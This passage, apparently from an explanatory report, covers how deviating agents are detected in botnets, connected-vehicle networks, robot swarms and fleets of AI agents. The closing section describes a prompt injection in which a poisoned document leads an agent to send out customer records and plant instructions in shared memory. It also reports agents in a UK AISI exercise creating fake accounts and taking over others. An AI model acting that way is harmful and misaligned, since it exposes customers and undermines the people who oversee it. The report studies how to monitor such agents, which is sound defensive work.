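| Scanning mail servers | 1 | 2%, 3% | 2%, 0.3% | 6%, 0.1% |
| Cracking passwords | 1 | 10%, 34% | 5%, under 0.1% | 0%, under 0.1% |
| Spam from the same kind of bot, five hours | 10 | 17%, 20% | 9%, 0.3% | 2%, 0.1% |

BotHunter scored far worse here than on its honeynet, but the two tests counted detections differently. García and colleagues divided each recording into five-minute periods and counted a miss for every period in which a method failed to flag an infected machine. A system that raised one correct alarm in six hours would score very badly, although one alarm may be all the company needs. The researchers themselves had also infected the machines, so BotHunter probably had no break-in to observe.

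In the first two rows, the same kind of bot did much the same thing, yet BClus's results differed considerably, which García and colleagues attribute to the background traffic. The scenario with ten infected machines gives mixed evidence on whether more infections make detection easier. CAMNEP did better than it had with one spamming bot, but BClus did worse.

In the mail-server scenario, the bot contacted its controller every 33 seconds, but CAMNEP detected it in only 2% of periods. One of CAMNEP's component detectors caught it in 77% of periods, with a false positive rate of about 1%. Combining that detector with less sensitive ones hid its signal, just as adding up scores across a fleet can hide one deviating agent.

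A rule that flagged every machine, which would be useless on a real network, had the highest F1 score (a combination of precision and detection rate) in four of the five scenarios. It could do so because García and colleagues left the background traffic, at least 90% of connections in these scenarios, out of the scores. The rule therefore lost points only for false alarms on the roughly 4% to 6% of connections that they had labelled as normal.

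### Networks the detector has not seen

Many botnets now encrypt their communication, but packet sizes and timing remain visible. An older system, *CoCoSpot*, used message lengths and similar features to recognise more than 88% of control connections from over 20 botnets, some of them encrypted. Its false positive rate was below 0.1%. On a network with ten million connections a day, a rate of 0.1% would still mean 10,000 false alarms daily.

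Results like these may also depend on the network where the researchers recorded the traffic. *Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection* (2026) criticises the common practice of dividing connections at random between training and test data. Connections from one recording then end up in both, so a detector can do well by recognising the recording. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) cites an extreme case in which classifiers reached high accuracy on a popular dataset from the destination port alone.

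Bhilwarawala and colleagues measured the effect of changing networks on five datasets of network attacks, most of them involving internet-connected devices such as cameras and sensors. When they trained and tested their model on all five datasets, its F1 score was 0.83. When they trained it on four and tested it on the fifth, its average score fell to 0.56. Five other neural networks averaged between 0.39 and 0.47 on that test. Testing on later traffic from the same datasets barely lowered the score, so the change of network mattered much more than the passage of time. They did not test encrypted botnets separately.

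Despite an F1 score of 0.56, the model's average correlation with the correct answers was −0.04, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. On two of the unseen datasets, the correlation was zero and the F1 score was 0.60. The model probably flagged almost every sample in those two datasets as an attack, since flagging every sample would give the same figures if 43% of them were attacks.

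Some of the fall reflects missing data. The datasets came from different recording tools and contained between 15% and 93% of the model's 46 features. Leaving out one large dataset also removed over a quarter of the training data. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a similar problem. The model that did best on familiar data did much worse when moved between two datasets, but those datasets shared only seven features.

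A company that installs such a detector could try adjusting the alarm threshold to its own traffic. That might have helped on one of the two datasets where the correlation was zero, because the model still ranked a random attack above a random innocent sample 82% of the time. On the other dataset it did so only 14% of the time, and no threshold would have made it useful. The company could find out which case applies by inserting recorded traffic from known bots into its own, as Gu and colleagues did.

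## Connected vehicles and the value of nearby witnesses

Other machines' traffic helps to hide an infected computer on a network, but the vehicles around a deviating car can also expose it, because they have cameras and radar that can measure what it is really doing.

Connected vehicles broadcast short radio messages, typically one to ten times a second, that give their position, speed, heading and acceleration. These are called Cooperative Awareness Messages in Europe and Basic Safety Messages in the United States. They let a car react to vehicles that its own sensors can't detect, such as one braking on the far side of a truck. The sender signs each message with a digital key that a trusted authority has certified.

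The signature proves that a certified vehicle sent the message and that nobody altered it on the way, but the message can still be false. A car will sign wrong positions with a valid key if an intruder takes over its computer or its satellite receiver fails. *Misbehavior Detection Using Collective Perception under Privacy Considerations* (Tsukada, Arii and colleagues, 2021) describes an attacker who broadcasts a false position in the gap between two moving cars to make the rear one brake hard. Researchers call the search for such false messages misbehaviour detection, and most of them use the term for faults as well as attacks.

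### Checking a signed message

The simplest checks test whether a message is physically plausible. If radio usually reaches 500 metres, a message that gives its sender's position as two kilometres away is suspect. A car is also suspect if a receiver first detects it 30 metres away, since most cars come into range gradually.

A receiver can also compare a message with earlier ones from the same car. Suppose a car reports a speed of 20 metres per second, and a second later reports the same speed from a position 60 metres further on. It should have moved about 20 metres, so at least one of its reports is wrong. A common tool for this is the Kalman filter, which predicts a car's next position from its past movement and allows for measurement error.

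The receiver can also use its own radar or camera to check a car's reported position. This evidence is much stronger because it doesn't come from the suspected car. But the sensors in Tsukada and colleagues' simulation reached only 80 metres, and a building or a lorry can block them.

Finally, the receiver can use other vehicles' sensors. In a Collective Perception Message, a car lists the objects its own sensors have detected, so a car with a clear view can confirm the presence of another car that the receiver can't see. According to the *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2016), plausibility checks work even where most nearby vehicles are dishonest, while comparisons between vehicles often need an honest majority nearby. If several colluding attackers surround a car, it may reject the honest reports.

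*A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) treats misbehaviour as a pattern of failures over time, so failing one check doesn't make a car a deviating agent. In *Data-centric Misbehavior Detection in VANETs* (2011), Ruj, Cavenaghi and colleagues proposed judging an alert by what its sender does next. If a car reports a crash ahead and then drives through the spot at full speed, its behaviour contradicts its alert. This is good evidence for a later investigation, but it comes too late for the driver behind, who has about a second to decide whether to brake.

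### A false braking message with one, three and ten neighbours

Suppose a compromised car broadcasts that it is braking hard while it continues at a steady speed. Its neighbours measure its speed and say whether they agree. Each neighbour contradicts the message 80% of the time if it is false and 5% of the time if it is true. One in 10,000 hard-braking messages is false, and a receiver rejects a message if more than half of the neighbours contradict it. If the neighbours' errors are independent, the results are:

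| Neighbours | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 5% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 90% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 97% | 0.0003% | 97% |

With one neighbour, more than 99% of the rejected messages would be about real emergencies, and ignoring one of those could cause a crash. Three neighbours are still too few, but ten are enough, almost entirely because they prevent false alarms.

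Errors shared by all the neighbours would remove most of this benefit. Suppose that in one genuine case in 1,000 the car brakes so briefly that every neighbour measures its speed too late. The precision with ten neighbours then falls from 97% to 9%, and adding more neighbours of the same kind won't raise it much. The calculation also assumes that the neighbours are honest, and a vote becomes unreliable if too many of them lie.

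### VeReMi and its successors

Until 2018, researchers mostly tested their checks on private simulations, which made the results hard to compare. van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2018), in *VeReMi*, published the first public dataset for the field. They simulated part of Luxembourg's traffic for 100 seconds starting at 3, 5 and 7 a.m., with about 37, 100 and 500 vehicles. On average 10%, 20% or 30% of the vehicles were attackers, and all the attackers in a run broadcast the same kind of false position:

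- a fixed position
- the true position plus a fixed offset
- a random position anywhere in the area
- a random position near the car
- normal positions at first, then the same position again and again, as if the car had stopped

With five repetitions of each combination, this made 225 simulations. The researchers then ran four simple checks on the messages that each car received.

| Check | What it flags | Did well against | Did badly against |
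|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance range | A position too far away for the radio to reach | Fixed position, random position | Both kinds of offset, false stop |
| Simple speed | Movement that doesn't fit the reported speed | Random position, random offset | Fixed position, fixed offset |
| Distance moved | Too little movement between messages | Fixed position, false stop in dense traffic | Both kinds of offset, random position |
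| Sudden appearance | An unknown car first heard from close by | Nothing, though it was less poor against the false stop | All the other attacks |

The fixed offset was difficult for all four. It moved every reported position by the same amount, about 290 metres, so the car still seemed to travel at the right speed. Against this attack in dense traffic, the distance check had a precision of 30% at every threshold. Flagging cars at random would have had the same precision, because 30% of the vehicles were attackers.

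The speed check also raised false alarms about cars that braked for traffic lights. If a car slows evenly from 15 to 7 metres per second between two messages a second apart, it covers 11 metres. Its average speed of 11 metres per second is 4 higher than the 7 it reports in the second message, which is enough for an alarm at the strictest setting of 2.5.

Denser traffic had mixed effects. The distance check detected the false stop best in dense traffic. The range check's results against the fixed offset varied widely between runs in the sparse traffic at 3 a.m. and much less in the denser traffic at 7 a.m. The same check did slightly worse against the fixed position in dense traffic if its threshold was above 500 metres. The kind of attack generally mattered more than the density, which is unsurprising because each check used only one sender's messages to one receiver, so extra neighbours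 added no evidence.

A witness's location can matter more than the number of witnesses. Van der Heijden and colleagues used the Gini index, a common measure of income inequality, to measure how unevenly errors fell on different receivers. The index is zero if every receiver has the same error rate. For the range check against the fixed position, missed detections were very uneven because the false position was plausible for cars close to it. A more distant car could have provided evidence that the position was false, but the check did not combine evidence from different cars.

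*VeReMi Extension* (Kamel, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) added sensor errors and more kinds of misbehaviour, including false speeds, message floods, and delayed or replayed messages. It has separate sets for rush hour and quieter afternoon traffic, each with 30% attackers. According to *MistralBSM* (2024), the simulated area covers 1.61 square kilometres and has a peak density of 67.4 vehicles per square kilometre. That is about 109 vehicles at the peak, some 33 of them attackers. In *VeReMi_Extension*, a labelled version of the data, only 59.5% of the 3.2 million records are normal.

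The newest version, *VeReMi NextGen* (Hermann, Remmers and colleagues, 2026), is somewhat closer to real conditions. It simulates urban and motorway traffic around Ingolstadt with 20% attackers and 15 attacks, including feigned braking. The training and test data come from separate areas, so a detector can't score well by memorising a junction, as botnet detectors may do with a familiar network. Hermann, Remmers and colleagues found these attacks harder to detect than those in the Extension.

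All these datasets contain fixed records, so they can't show whether a false message causes a crash. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) describes a test framework that also records how vehicles respond and the effects on traffic. Those records would let an overseer set stricter thresholds for dangerous false messages than for harmless ones.

### What more traffic adds and takes away

The message counts in VeReMi give a rough idea of how many witnesses a car has. An estimated 10 vehicles were on the simulated roads at any one time around 3 a.m., 42 around 5 a.m. and 210 around 7 a.m. Each message reached an average of about 4, 6 and 23 other vehicles at those hours. A twentyfold increase in traffic between 3 a.m. and 7 a.m. therefore brought only about six times as many potential witnesses. Lost messages may explain part of this difference, but vehicles spreading out over more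 streets would have the same effect.

The simulation probably understates radio loss, because its vehicles sent only one message a second. At the simulated data rate of six megabits per second, a 300-byte message occupies the channel for 0.4 milliseconds. If all 210 vehicles were within range of one another, they would use about 8% of the channel at one message a second and 84% at ten, when messages would often collide. An attacker can make this worse by flooding the channel. *Evaluating the impact of adversarial traffic patterns on vanet communication* (2026) simulates flooding in which every vehicle sends 50 extra messages, for a total of 510 messages with ten vehicles and 2,550 with 50.

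Lost messages also delay any judgement that depends on other vehicles' feedback. *IPEK* (2026), which tests a way of scoring vehicles' trustworthiness, acknowledges this problem. It used only one density, 150 vehicles in four square kilometres, and warns against applying its detection rates to congested cities.

Tsukada and colleagues provide more direct evidence that witnesses help, although they did not isolate the effect of density. In their simulation, 10% of the vehicles were attackers, which falsified 30% of their messages. A receiver tracked its neighbours with Kalman filters and rejected messages from a new car unless it was at the edge of radio range or a sensor could detect it.

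| Evidence used | False messages rejected | Valid messages rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Own 60° front sensor | 86.0% | 24.0% |
| Own 360° sensor | 85.8% | 22.8% |
| Front sensor and other vehicles' reports | 87.0% | 18.2% |
| 360° sensor and other vehicles' reports | 88.3% | 16.1% |

Other vehicles' reports reduced false alarms much more than a better sensor did. They helped because many valid messages came from cars hidden from the receiver by buildings or heavy vehicles. Dense traffic has more vehicles that block the view, but also more that have a clear view past the obstruction.

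Nearby witnesses help only if they are real cars. In a Sybil attack, one participant poses as many. Suppose eight of the ten neighbours contradict the false braking message. If the attacker invents six cars that support it, the vote is eight against eight and the receiver no longer rejects the message. If there is only one real neighbour, the attacker needs to invent only one car. Dense traffic therefore forces the attacker to invent more cars, but it also makes them much harder to notice. Cars that don't show up on anyone's radar are conspicuous on an empty road, whereas in a traffic jam every car has real neighbours it can't see.

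The VeReMi Extension includes four Sybil attacks, one of which simulates congestion. Tsukada and colleagues' method somewhat limits the damage from such attacks, because it accepts a sensor report only if the sender has itself passed the checks and the reported object is within the sender's sensor range.

### From a rejected message to a revoked car

The best row in Tsukada and colleagues' results has a likelihood ratio of only about 5.5. In their simulation, 3% of messages were false, which gives a precision of 15%. If one car in 10,000 were an attacker and it falsified the same share of its messages as each simulated attacker did, only about one rejected message in 6,100 would be false. The system may be able to tolerate this if rejection means ignoring one message out of many. But a rejection is useless as grounds for accusing a car, because a sound car that sent one message a second would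 have about ten rejected every minute.

A record of many messages would be much better evidence. After 100 messages, a sound car has about 16 rejections on average and the attacker about 38. If the errors are independent, probably none of 100,000 sound cars would reach 38. After 20 messages, the averages are about three and eight, and around 900 sound cars would have eight or more. In practice the record has to be longer, because rejections come in runs. For example, a car that emerges from behind a building keeps having its messages rejected until some sensor detects it.

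Privacy rules make such a record hard to build. A permanent identifier would allow anyone with a radio to follow a car around town, so cars use temporary identifiers, called pseudonyms, and change them regularly (every 100 seconds in Tsukada and colleagues' simulation). A nearby car can often link a new pseudonym to the old one, because the first message under the new one fits the predicted path of a car it was already tracking. But a car that first encounters the same vehicle across town an hour later can't connect it to any earlier record. Pseudonyms can also help a Sybil attacker if a car holds several valid ones and can use them at the same time.

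A central body can collect evidence from many encounters. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2023), a European standard, specifies how vehicles report local detections to a Misbehaviour Authority. If the evidence against a car is strong enough, its certificates can be revoked so that other vehicles ignore its messages. But someone has to be able to link the car's pseudonyms, or it will continue under the next one. Linking pseudonyms also makes it possible to track cars, so this power needs strict limits. The authority also has to allow for false accusations, since a compromised car can report an honest one. Even after revocation, a car can still drive dangerously.

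UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires carmakers to monitor vehicles continually after registration and to be able to detect attacks from vehicle data and logs, while respecting owners' privacy. Carmakers must report the results to an approval authority at least once a year, and the authority can withdraw their certificate if the reporting or response is inadequate. The regulation's list of threats includes Sybil attacks and malicious messages between vehicles.

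A carmaker can monitor the internal systems of its own cars, which a Misbehaviour Authority can't, but it may never learn what other makers' cars detected. The regulation also doesn't specify how well the monitoring has to work. It refers to minimum performance levels adopted by approval authorities, and requires makers to deal with threats "within a reasonable timeframe". A carmaker's approved process could therefore still take a long time to find a single compromised car.

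### When every car has the same fault

In November 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed lanes. Even if a different car made each entry, only 0.25% of the fleet was involved.

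A detector that compared each car with the rest of the fleet might have flagged those 11 and passed the other 4,477. But the fault was in the driving software, so a car that passed may not yet have encountered the kind of closure that triggers it. Taking the 11 cars off the road would have left the fault in the others. To find it, the overseer has to group the evidence by situation and measure how often cars in the fleet enter a closed lane when they encounter one. Fleets of AI agents that run on one model have the same weakness.

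Adding witnesses doesn't help here if they are all Waymo cars, because they may misread the same cones. Police officers, road crews and other makers' vehicles don't rely on Waymo's software. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, California's motor vehicle department reported that three Waymo cars had driven into construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and that another had tried to pass a highway patrol car holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem and was still working on a remedy.

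A software update can repair every car at once, but the overseer still has to check that it worked. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that the cars were recalled for driving past ramp-closure signs into those zones. Another Waymo recall, in December 2025, concerned cars that drove past stopped school buses. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the US road-safety regulator began examining in November 2026 whether that fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date when Waymo said every car had the new software.

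## When robots in a swarm judge one another

A swarm of drones searching a collapsed mine, or of underwater robots surveying a reef, may have no overseer who can collect logs from every robot and send each one a repair, as a carmaker can with its cars. The robots can be out of range of any base, and each can sense and contact only the few closest to it, so a robot's neighbours have to notice if it goes wrong.

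*Proactive—reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (Oğuz, Garone and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off between using a central monitor and having robots monitor one another. A central monitor is very good at catching intermittent faults, but it works poorly in large swarms, and if it fails, the whole swarm loses its protection. Having robots monitor one another avoids this single point of failure but tends to be less accurate and slower. Robots can also check themselves, but a robot with a dead battery can't report the fault.

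A swarm needs to detect faulty robots even though it has spare members. The spares compensate fairly well for a robot that stops completely, but one that only partly works can do much more harm. Lau (2011) cites a task in which robots had to gather together and a partial motor failure in one robot anchored the whole swarm. *A Survey on Swarming With Micro Air Vehicles* warns that one small drone's errors could hinder a swarm in the same way.

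### How robots spot the odd one out

Robots can compare one another with a peer group, as security software does with office staff, but they have to work with what a small machine can sense. Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis (2017), in *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms*, simulated 20 wheeled robots, each 7.5 cm across, in an arena of three by three metres. The robots repeat this procedure every ten seconds:

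1. Each robot watches the others within a metre and records six yes-or-no features of each one's behaviour: whether it usually has a neighbour within 15 cm, whether it usually has one between 15 and 30 cm away, whether it is moving, whether it turns while moving, whether it turns when others are near, and whether it turns when nobody is.
2. The robots exchange these records and adopt the majority's answer for each feature, which removes some of the sensor noise.
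3. Each robot checks how common each pattern of six answers is among the robots it has observed. It treats common patterns as normal and rare ones as abnormal.
4. It repeats this check ten times a second for nine seconds, then votes on each neighbour according to the majority of its results.
5. Once a robot has received more than five votes on a neighbour, it records the verdict and passes it on through the swarm.

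The third step uses a model of the immune system, which has to tolerate the body's abundant tissues and attack rare intruders. The model likewise tolerates common behaviour, so nobody has to describe normal behaviour in advance. In an earlier version, described by Tarapore, Lima and colleagues in *To err is robotic, to tolerate immunological*, a robot tolerated any pattern shown by at least two of its ten nearest neighbours. It also tolerated a lone pattern that differed from a common one in only one feature.

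In the 2017 tests, one robot in 20 had one of seven faults while the swarm performed four simple tasks, such as flocking or gathering. The swarm identified the faulty robot 89% of the time on average if one or both of its wheels had stopped, or if its proximity sensors were stuck at their maximum or gave random readings. It did so 55% of the time if those sensors were stuck at zero, partly because the other robots moved out of the blind robot's way and made its behaviour look normal.

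A fault in the sensor that locates other robots was the hardest to find. The swarm detected it 32% of the time in the simple tasks and 1% when foraging, mainly because the robots seldom needed that sensor. Such a fault does little harm until a robot relies on the sensor, but a detector based on behaviour can't give warning before then.

The swarm wrongly flagged sound robots between 1% and 3% of the time. At a rate of 2%, a swarm of 20 with one faulty robot would flag an average of 0.38 sound robots and 0.89 faulty ones at any moment, so 70% of the flagged robots would be faulty. With one faulty robot in 1,000, that share would fall to about 4%.

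Detection took about 51 seconds on average when the robots' clocks agreed and 127 seconds when they were a few seconds apart. CORDIS's *Novel fault-detection technology for environmental monitoring by robot teams*, a summary of the EU-funded project, reports detection within three minutes in more than 90% of tested cases. In the earlier study, the median number of false alarms per run fell from 15 to 0.5 when robots waited for 100 abnormal results in a row. In a related test, the median delay rose from 12 to 27 seconds.

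That study also tested swarms of 20 to 100 robots at the same density. Size made little difference, except that a robot circling on the spot was harder to find in larger swarms because larger clusters formed around it. *Fault Detection in a Swarm of Physical Robots* (Tarapore, Timmis and Christensen, 2019) applied the method to seven real robots. In three tasks, the robots reliably detected sensor and motor faults in one another, even when the swarm changed its behaviour during operation.

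### When the whole swarm changes

A detector with a fixed description of normal behaviour would flag every robot whenever the swarm started a new task. Tarapore and colleagues had all 20 simulated robots switch task and later switch back, all at once or one by one at intervals of up to 25 seconds. False alarms averaged no more than 1%, but rose to 3% for a couple of minutes when the researchers removed the robots' foraging site.

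The method can't distinguish a new task from a shared fault. In the earlier study by Tarapore and colleagues, a stopped robot counted as abnormal if the other 19 kept moving but normal if all 20 stopped. That is right for a planned halt but wrong for a common-mode failure, such as a bad software update that freezes every robot. Even two neighbouring robots with the same wheel broken might pass as normal, because two are enough for a behaviour to count as common.

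### From faults to lies

None of the robots in these tests deliberately sent false information, not even the faulty ones. A robot that did could easily abuse the method. Three of the six features depend partly on what a robot reports about its own turning. The robots also accept a neighbour's report of a verdict without checking the votes behind it, so a single dishonest robot could falsely announce that the swarm had voted against an honest one.

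In computer science, a Byzantine agent is one that may behave arbitrarily, including by telling different lies to different peers. Even one makes it hard for a swarm to agree on a simple order. Suppose robot B tells robot A to return to base, but robot C reports that B told it to carry on. Either B has given two different orders or C is lying, and A can't tell which. With a fourth robot, the honest ones can compare what each of them heard from B and follow the majority.

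In general, agreement requires more than three times as many robots as liars, so seven robots can agree with two liars among them, but six can't. This limit assumes that messages are unsigned, and it applies even if every robot can reach every other directly and no message is lost or late. If B had to sign its orders with a key only it could use, C would need to show B's signed order to carry on, and the limit would no longer apply.

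In *Decentralized Vision-Based Byzantine Agent Detection in Multi-Robot Systems with IOTA Smart Contracts*, Salimpour, Keramat and colleagues (2022) used the same ratio, with four real robots to allow for one liar. When all four had photographed the same place, a server compared the six possible pairs of images and added a point to both robots' scores for each mismatch. If one robot submits a doctored image and every comparison is correct, that robot gets three points and each honest robot gets one. A liar therefore can't raise another robot's score without raising its own faster. But the server has to be trustworthy, so this swarm does have a kind of central monitor.

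### Discarding extreme values

Robots often need to agree on a number instead of an order. Suppose seven drones are following a boat and have to agree on its distance along the coast. Each drone receives the other six estimates. To allow for two drones reporting false estimates, it discards the two highest and two lowest of the seven and averages the rest.

| Honest estimates (metres) | Lies | Plain average | Average after discarding |
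|---|---|---|---|
| 98, 99, 100, 101, 102 | 500, 500 | 214 | 101 |
| 98, 99, 100, 101, 102 | 0, 500 | 143 | 100 |
| 98, 99, 100, 101 | 500, 500, 500 | 271 | 234 |

With no more than two lying robots, any false estimate that remains must fall between two honest ones, so it can't do much damage. A third lying robot breaks the method, as the last row shows.

In a real swarm, each robot receives messages only from its neighbours, so the robots repeat this step until their values converge. Convergence depends on a property of the communication network called robustness. Roughly, a network is robust if, for any two separate groups of robots, at least one group contains a robot with enough neighbours outside that group.

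Robots in a network with many links can still fail to agree. Suppose two groups of ten robots are fully connected internally, and each robot is also linked to its own partner in the other group. Cutting this network in two would require removing ten robots. But if one group starts at 100 and the other at 200, and each robot discards the highest and lowest values it receives, every robot discards its partner's value. The groups never agree, even though no robot sends a false value.

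In *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (2023), Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues found that this approach works poorly in large swarms. They simulated 200 honest robots tracking a moving target among 100 liars. When the robots allowed for all 100 liars, news of the target's movements could not spread, because more than 100 honest robots would have had to see the target themselves before the others accepted it. When the robots allowed for only 15, some of the swarm followed the target, but the liars never lost their influence.

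### Accusations that cost the accuser

Wardega and colleagues proposed a blocklist instead. A robot that catches another in a lie broadcasts a signed accusation, which the others pass on. Because a liar could accuse an honest robot, the protocol treats each accusation only as evidence that at least one of the two is lying.

In one seven-robot example, robots B and G report false positions for a target. Robot A travels to the place B reported, finds nothing and accuses B. Robot F does the same with G. Robot D can see the real target, so it accuses both. Every robot then runs the same algorithm, which picks as many accusations as possible without including any robot in more than one. It picks A's accusation against B and D's against G, and the swarm ignores later sightings from all four. A and D, which are honest, still follow the target and pass on messages. C, E and F remain trusted.

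If honest robots never accuse one another, every accusation involves at least one liar. Two liars can appear in at most two of the chosen pairs, so they can put at most two honest robots on the list, however many they accuse. But catching every liar requires enough separate witnesses. If only D had caught B and G, and nobody else had made an accusation, the algorithm could have paired D with only one of them, and the other would have stayed trusted.

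In the simulation with 100 liars, every honest robot blocked all of them within about 400 time steps. The protocol also worked for position estimation with 120 honest robots and 50 liars, and for clock synchronisation with 100 honest robots and 45 liars.

However, this method also excludes many honest robots. In the clock test, only 50 of the honest robots could read the reference clock and accuse others. Blocking 45 liars by pairing each with an honest accuser would have removed 45 of those 50 from the trusted sources. The swarm still kept good time because one trusted clock is enough, but losing that many sources would harm a task that needs many independent measurements.

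The assumption that honest robots never make false accusations is also hard to meet. Each of 200 honest robots could accuse any of the other 199, which makes 39,800 possible false accusations. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of happening by mistake, there would be about four, and each could put two honest robots on the list without catching a liar. Wardega and colleagues leave this problem to future work. They also rely on a central authority to issue identities before the mission, so a liar can't invent extra accusers the way a Sybil attacker does on the road.

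### Paying to be heard

Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo proposed a token economy in 2023, in which a robot that lies loses its ability to take part. The accounts are on a blockchain, a shared record that no single robot can rewrite.

Suppose each of seven robots pays one token to submit a reading, and those whose readings agree share the pot. The five honest robots get 1.4 tokens each and the two liars get nothing. A liar that starts with 20 tokens can submit only 20 false readings. It can't accuse other robots, so it can bankrupt an honest one only if there are enough liars to outweigh the honest readings. An honest robot with a bad sensor would also run out of tokens. That is acceptable if the aim is to keep bad data out, but it would be unfair to treat the robot as guilty.

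In *BayesCPF*, Chin and Pinciroli (2025) describe Strobel and colleagues' blockchain methods as more robust against malicious robots but computationally demanding. That matters for small robots with weak processors. Salimpour and colleagues found that their own ledger added little computational load, but they ran the image comparison on the server.

### Judging movement instead of testimony

A robot can also do harm by where it goes. *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (Wenger, Eberhard and Ebel, 2025) studies robots that spread out to watch an area, each covering the part closest to it. An antagonist that moves to a particular spot drives the others away and can then hide whatever happens there, because no other robot is watching that spot.

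Wenger and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated normal runs to estimate how likely each movement is, given the area's shape and the other robots' positions. A detector, which needs no examples of antagonists, then averages the log probabilities of a robot's movements and flags the robot if the average is too low.

They tested it on 1,000 simulated runs for each kind of antagonist, with three to 20 robots and one antagonist per run. Some antagonists drove straight to their target, some behaved normally at first and then crept towards it, and some broadcast false positions until they arrived. The detector caught at least 80% of each kind and wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of normal robots. It did slightly worse in 206 runs with three to five real robots. At a 5% false positive rate, a swarm with 19 normal robots would have about a 62% chance of flagging at least one of them if errors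 were independent, so expelling every flagged robot would be rash.

This method has no accusations or votes, so lying robots can't use false accusations to get honest ones expelled. Each robot broadcasts its own position and can assess the others from the positions they broadcast. But a robot that broadcasts false positions looks normal until it reveals its true one, when it seems to jump. In the small arena used for the real robots, some jumps were too short to show up in the average. A rule that flagged any single unlikely movement caught these robots much more often, but it raised too many false alarms in longer runs.

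A Byzantine agent might also exploit the method by broadcasting different positions to different peers. An honest robot that responded sensibly to the position it received could then look odd to a neighbour that had received a different one. Wenger and colleagues did not test this.

### Tolerating a deviator without finding it

Both swarms tolerate a deviating agent without identifying it. The seven drones discard extreme values but don't determine which drone sent false values. Robot A follows the majority of four but still can't tell whether B gave two different orders or C misreported one.

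Identifying faulty robots is pointless when every robot is faulty, because expelling them all would leave no swarm. Chin and Pinciroli studied this case with robots that estimate how much of a floor is black while all their sensors gradually deteriorate. Each robot estimates its own sensor's accuracy and corrects for it. If a sensor is right 80% of the time and reports black on 56% of readings, the true share of black is (0.56 + 0.8 − 1) / (2 × 0.8 − 1), or 60%. The correction fails as accuracy approaches 50%, where the readings contain no information.

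Tolerating deviating agents is enough if they can do harm only through their messages and their number stays within the limit the swarm was built for. It isn't enough when a robot anchors the others or blocks their way, because the robot stays where it is even if they ignore its messages. Tolerance can also hide a shrinking safety margin. The seven drones get a good estimate when one or two of them report false values, so nothing warns them before a third moves the estimate from about 100 metres to 234.

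Some methods remove a deviating robot's influence only for as long as necessary. Oğuz and colleagues have robots compare information that arrives by two routes, switch to the backup route when the two disagree too much, and switch back once the fault has passed. This suits a robot whose satellite signal drops out between buildings. In one of Wenger and colleagues' examples, once the robots had detected the antagonist, they ignored its position. One of them then moved in to watch the spot the antagonist had tried to control, and the swarm covered the whole area with one robot fewer.

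The blocklist can include honest robots as well as liars. If every liar on it is paired with an honest robot, its precision is exactly 50%. That is enough for deciding whose sightings to ignore, but an engineer who recovered the seven robots would have to inspect four of them to find the two that lied.

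## What counts as one agent when the fleet is made of copies

The seven robots are separate machines with separate faults, so the engineer knows what to inspect. AI agents are harder to separate. A company's agents may all run on one model and so share its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Their sessions then differ only in their prompts, their memory, what they read and some randomness in how the model chooses its words. When one session sends out customer records, the fault may lie in that session alone or in something the sessions share, such as the weights.

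### From one action to the whole model

Suppose the company's 100,000 daily sessions all run on one model and come from 5,000 user accounts and 40 deployments. A deployment is the model set up for one job, with its own prompt, tools and memory. Each session divides its 50 actions among four subagents, which are further copies of the model that each do part of the task. In the hijacked session, one subagent opened the poisoned document and took five actions to send out the records.

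| Suspect | Number a day | Base rate | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 5,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Block the transfer |
| Subagent | 400,000 | 1 in 400,000 | Stop it and discard its results |
| Session | 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | End it and check others that opened the document |
| Account | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | Replace its passwords and access keys |
| Deployment | 40 | 1 in 40 | Clear its memory and correct its prompt |
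| Model | 1 | All or none | Retrain or replace it |

The right remedy depends on how far the cause reaches. If the hidden instructions affected only one session, ending it is enough. But if the subagent saved them in memory shared by the whole deployment, another 2,500 sessions will read them tomorrow. If the model obeys such instructions wherever it finds them, the model itself is vulnerable, and the other 99,999 sessions were unaffected only because nobody sent them the document.

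Judging whole accounts or deployments improves precision only if the detector combines the evidence from several sessions in some better way than flagging every unit that contains a session alarm. Larger units have higher base rates, but they are also more likely to contain a false alarm. The detector's 100 false alarms a day fall on about 99 different accounts, so flagging accounts this way hardly changes precision. Flagging deployments is worse, because each has 2,500 sessions, with a 92% chance that at least one sets off a false alarm. The company would suspect about 37 of its 40 deployments every day.

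Counting accounts is also a poor way to count agents. In UK AISI's hacking exercise, one agent set up several fake accounts, which an overseer counting accounts would have taken for several suspects. Later agents took over accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the same overseer would have taken several agents for one suspect.

### Nine runs in 43

The same exercise shows how a behaviour can be rare across a fleet but common in one situation. UK AISI was comparing a new cyber range (a simulated network) with an existing one, and gave each agent a task such as finding a protected piece of data. The agents worked in virtual machines isolated from UK AISI's other systems, but they had access to the open internet to download tools. UK AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full ability. Anthropic includes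 such safeguards with its general-release models.

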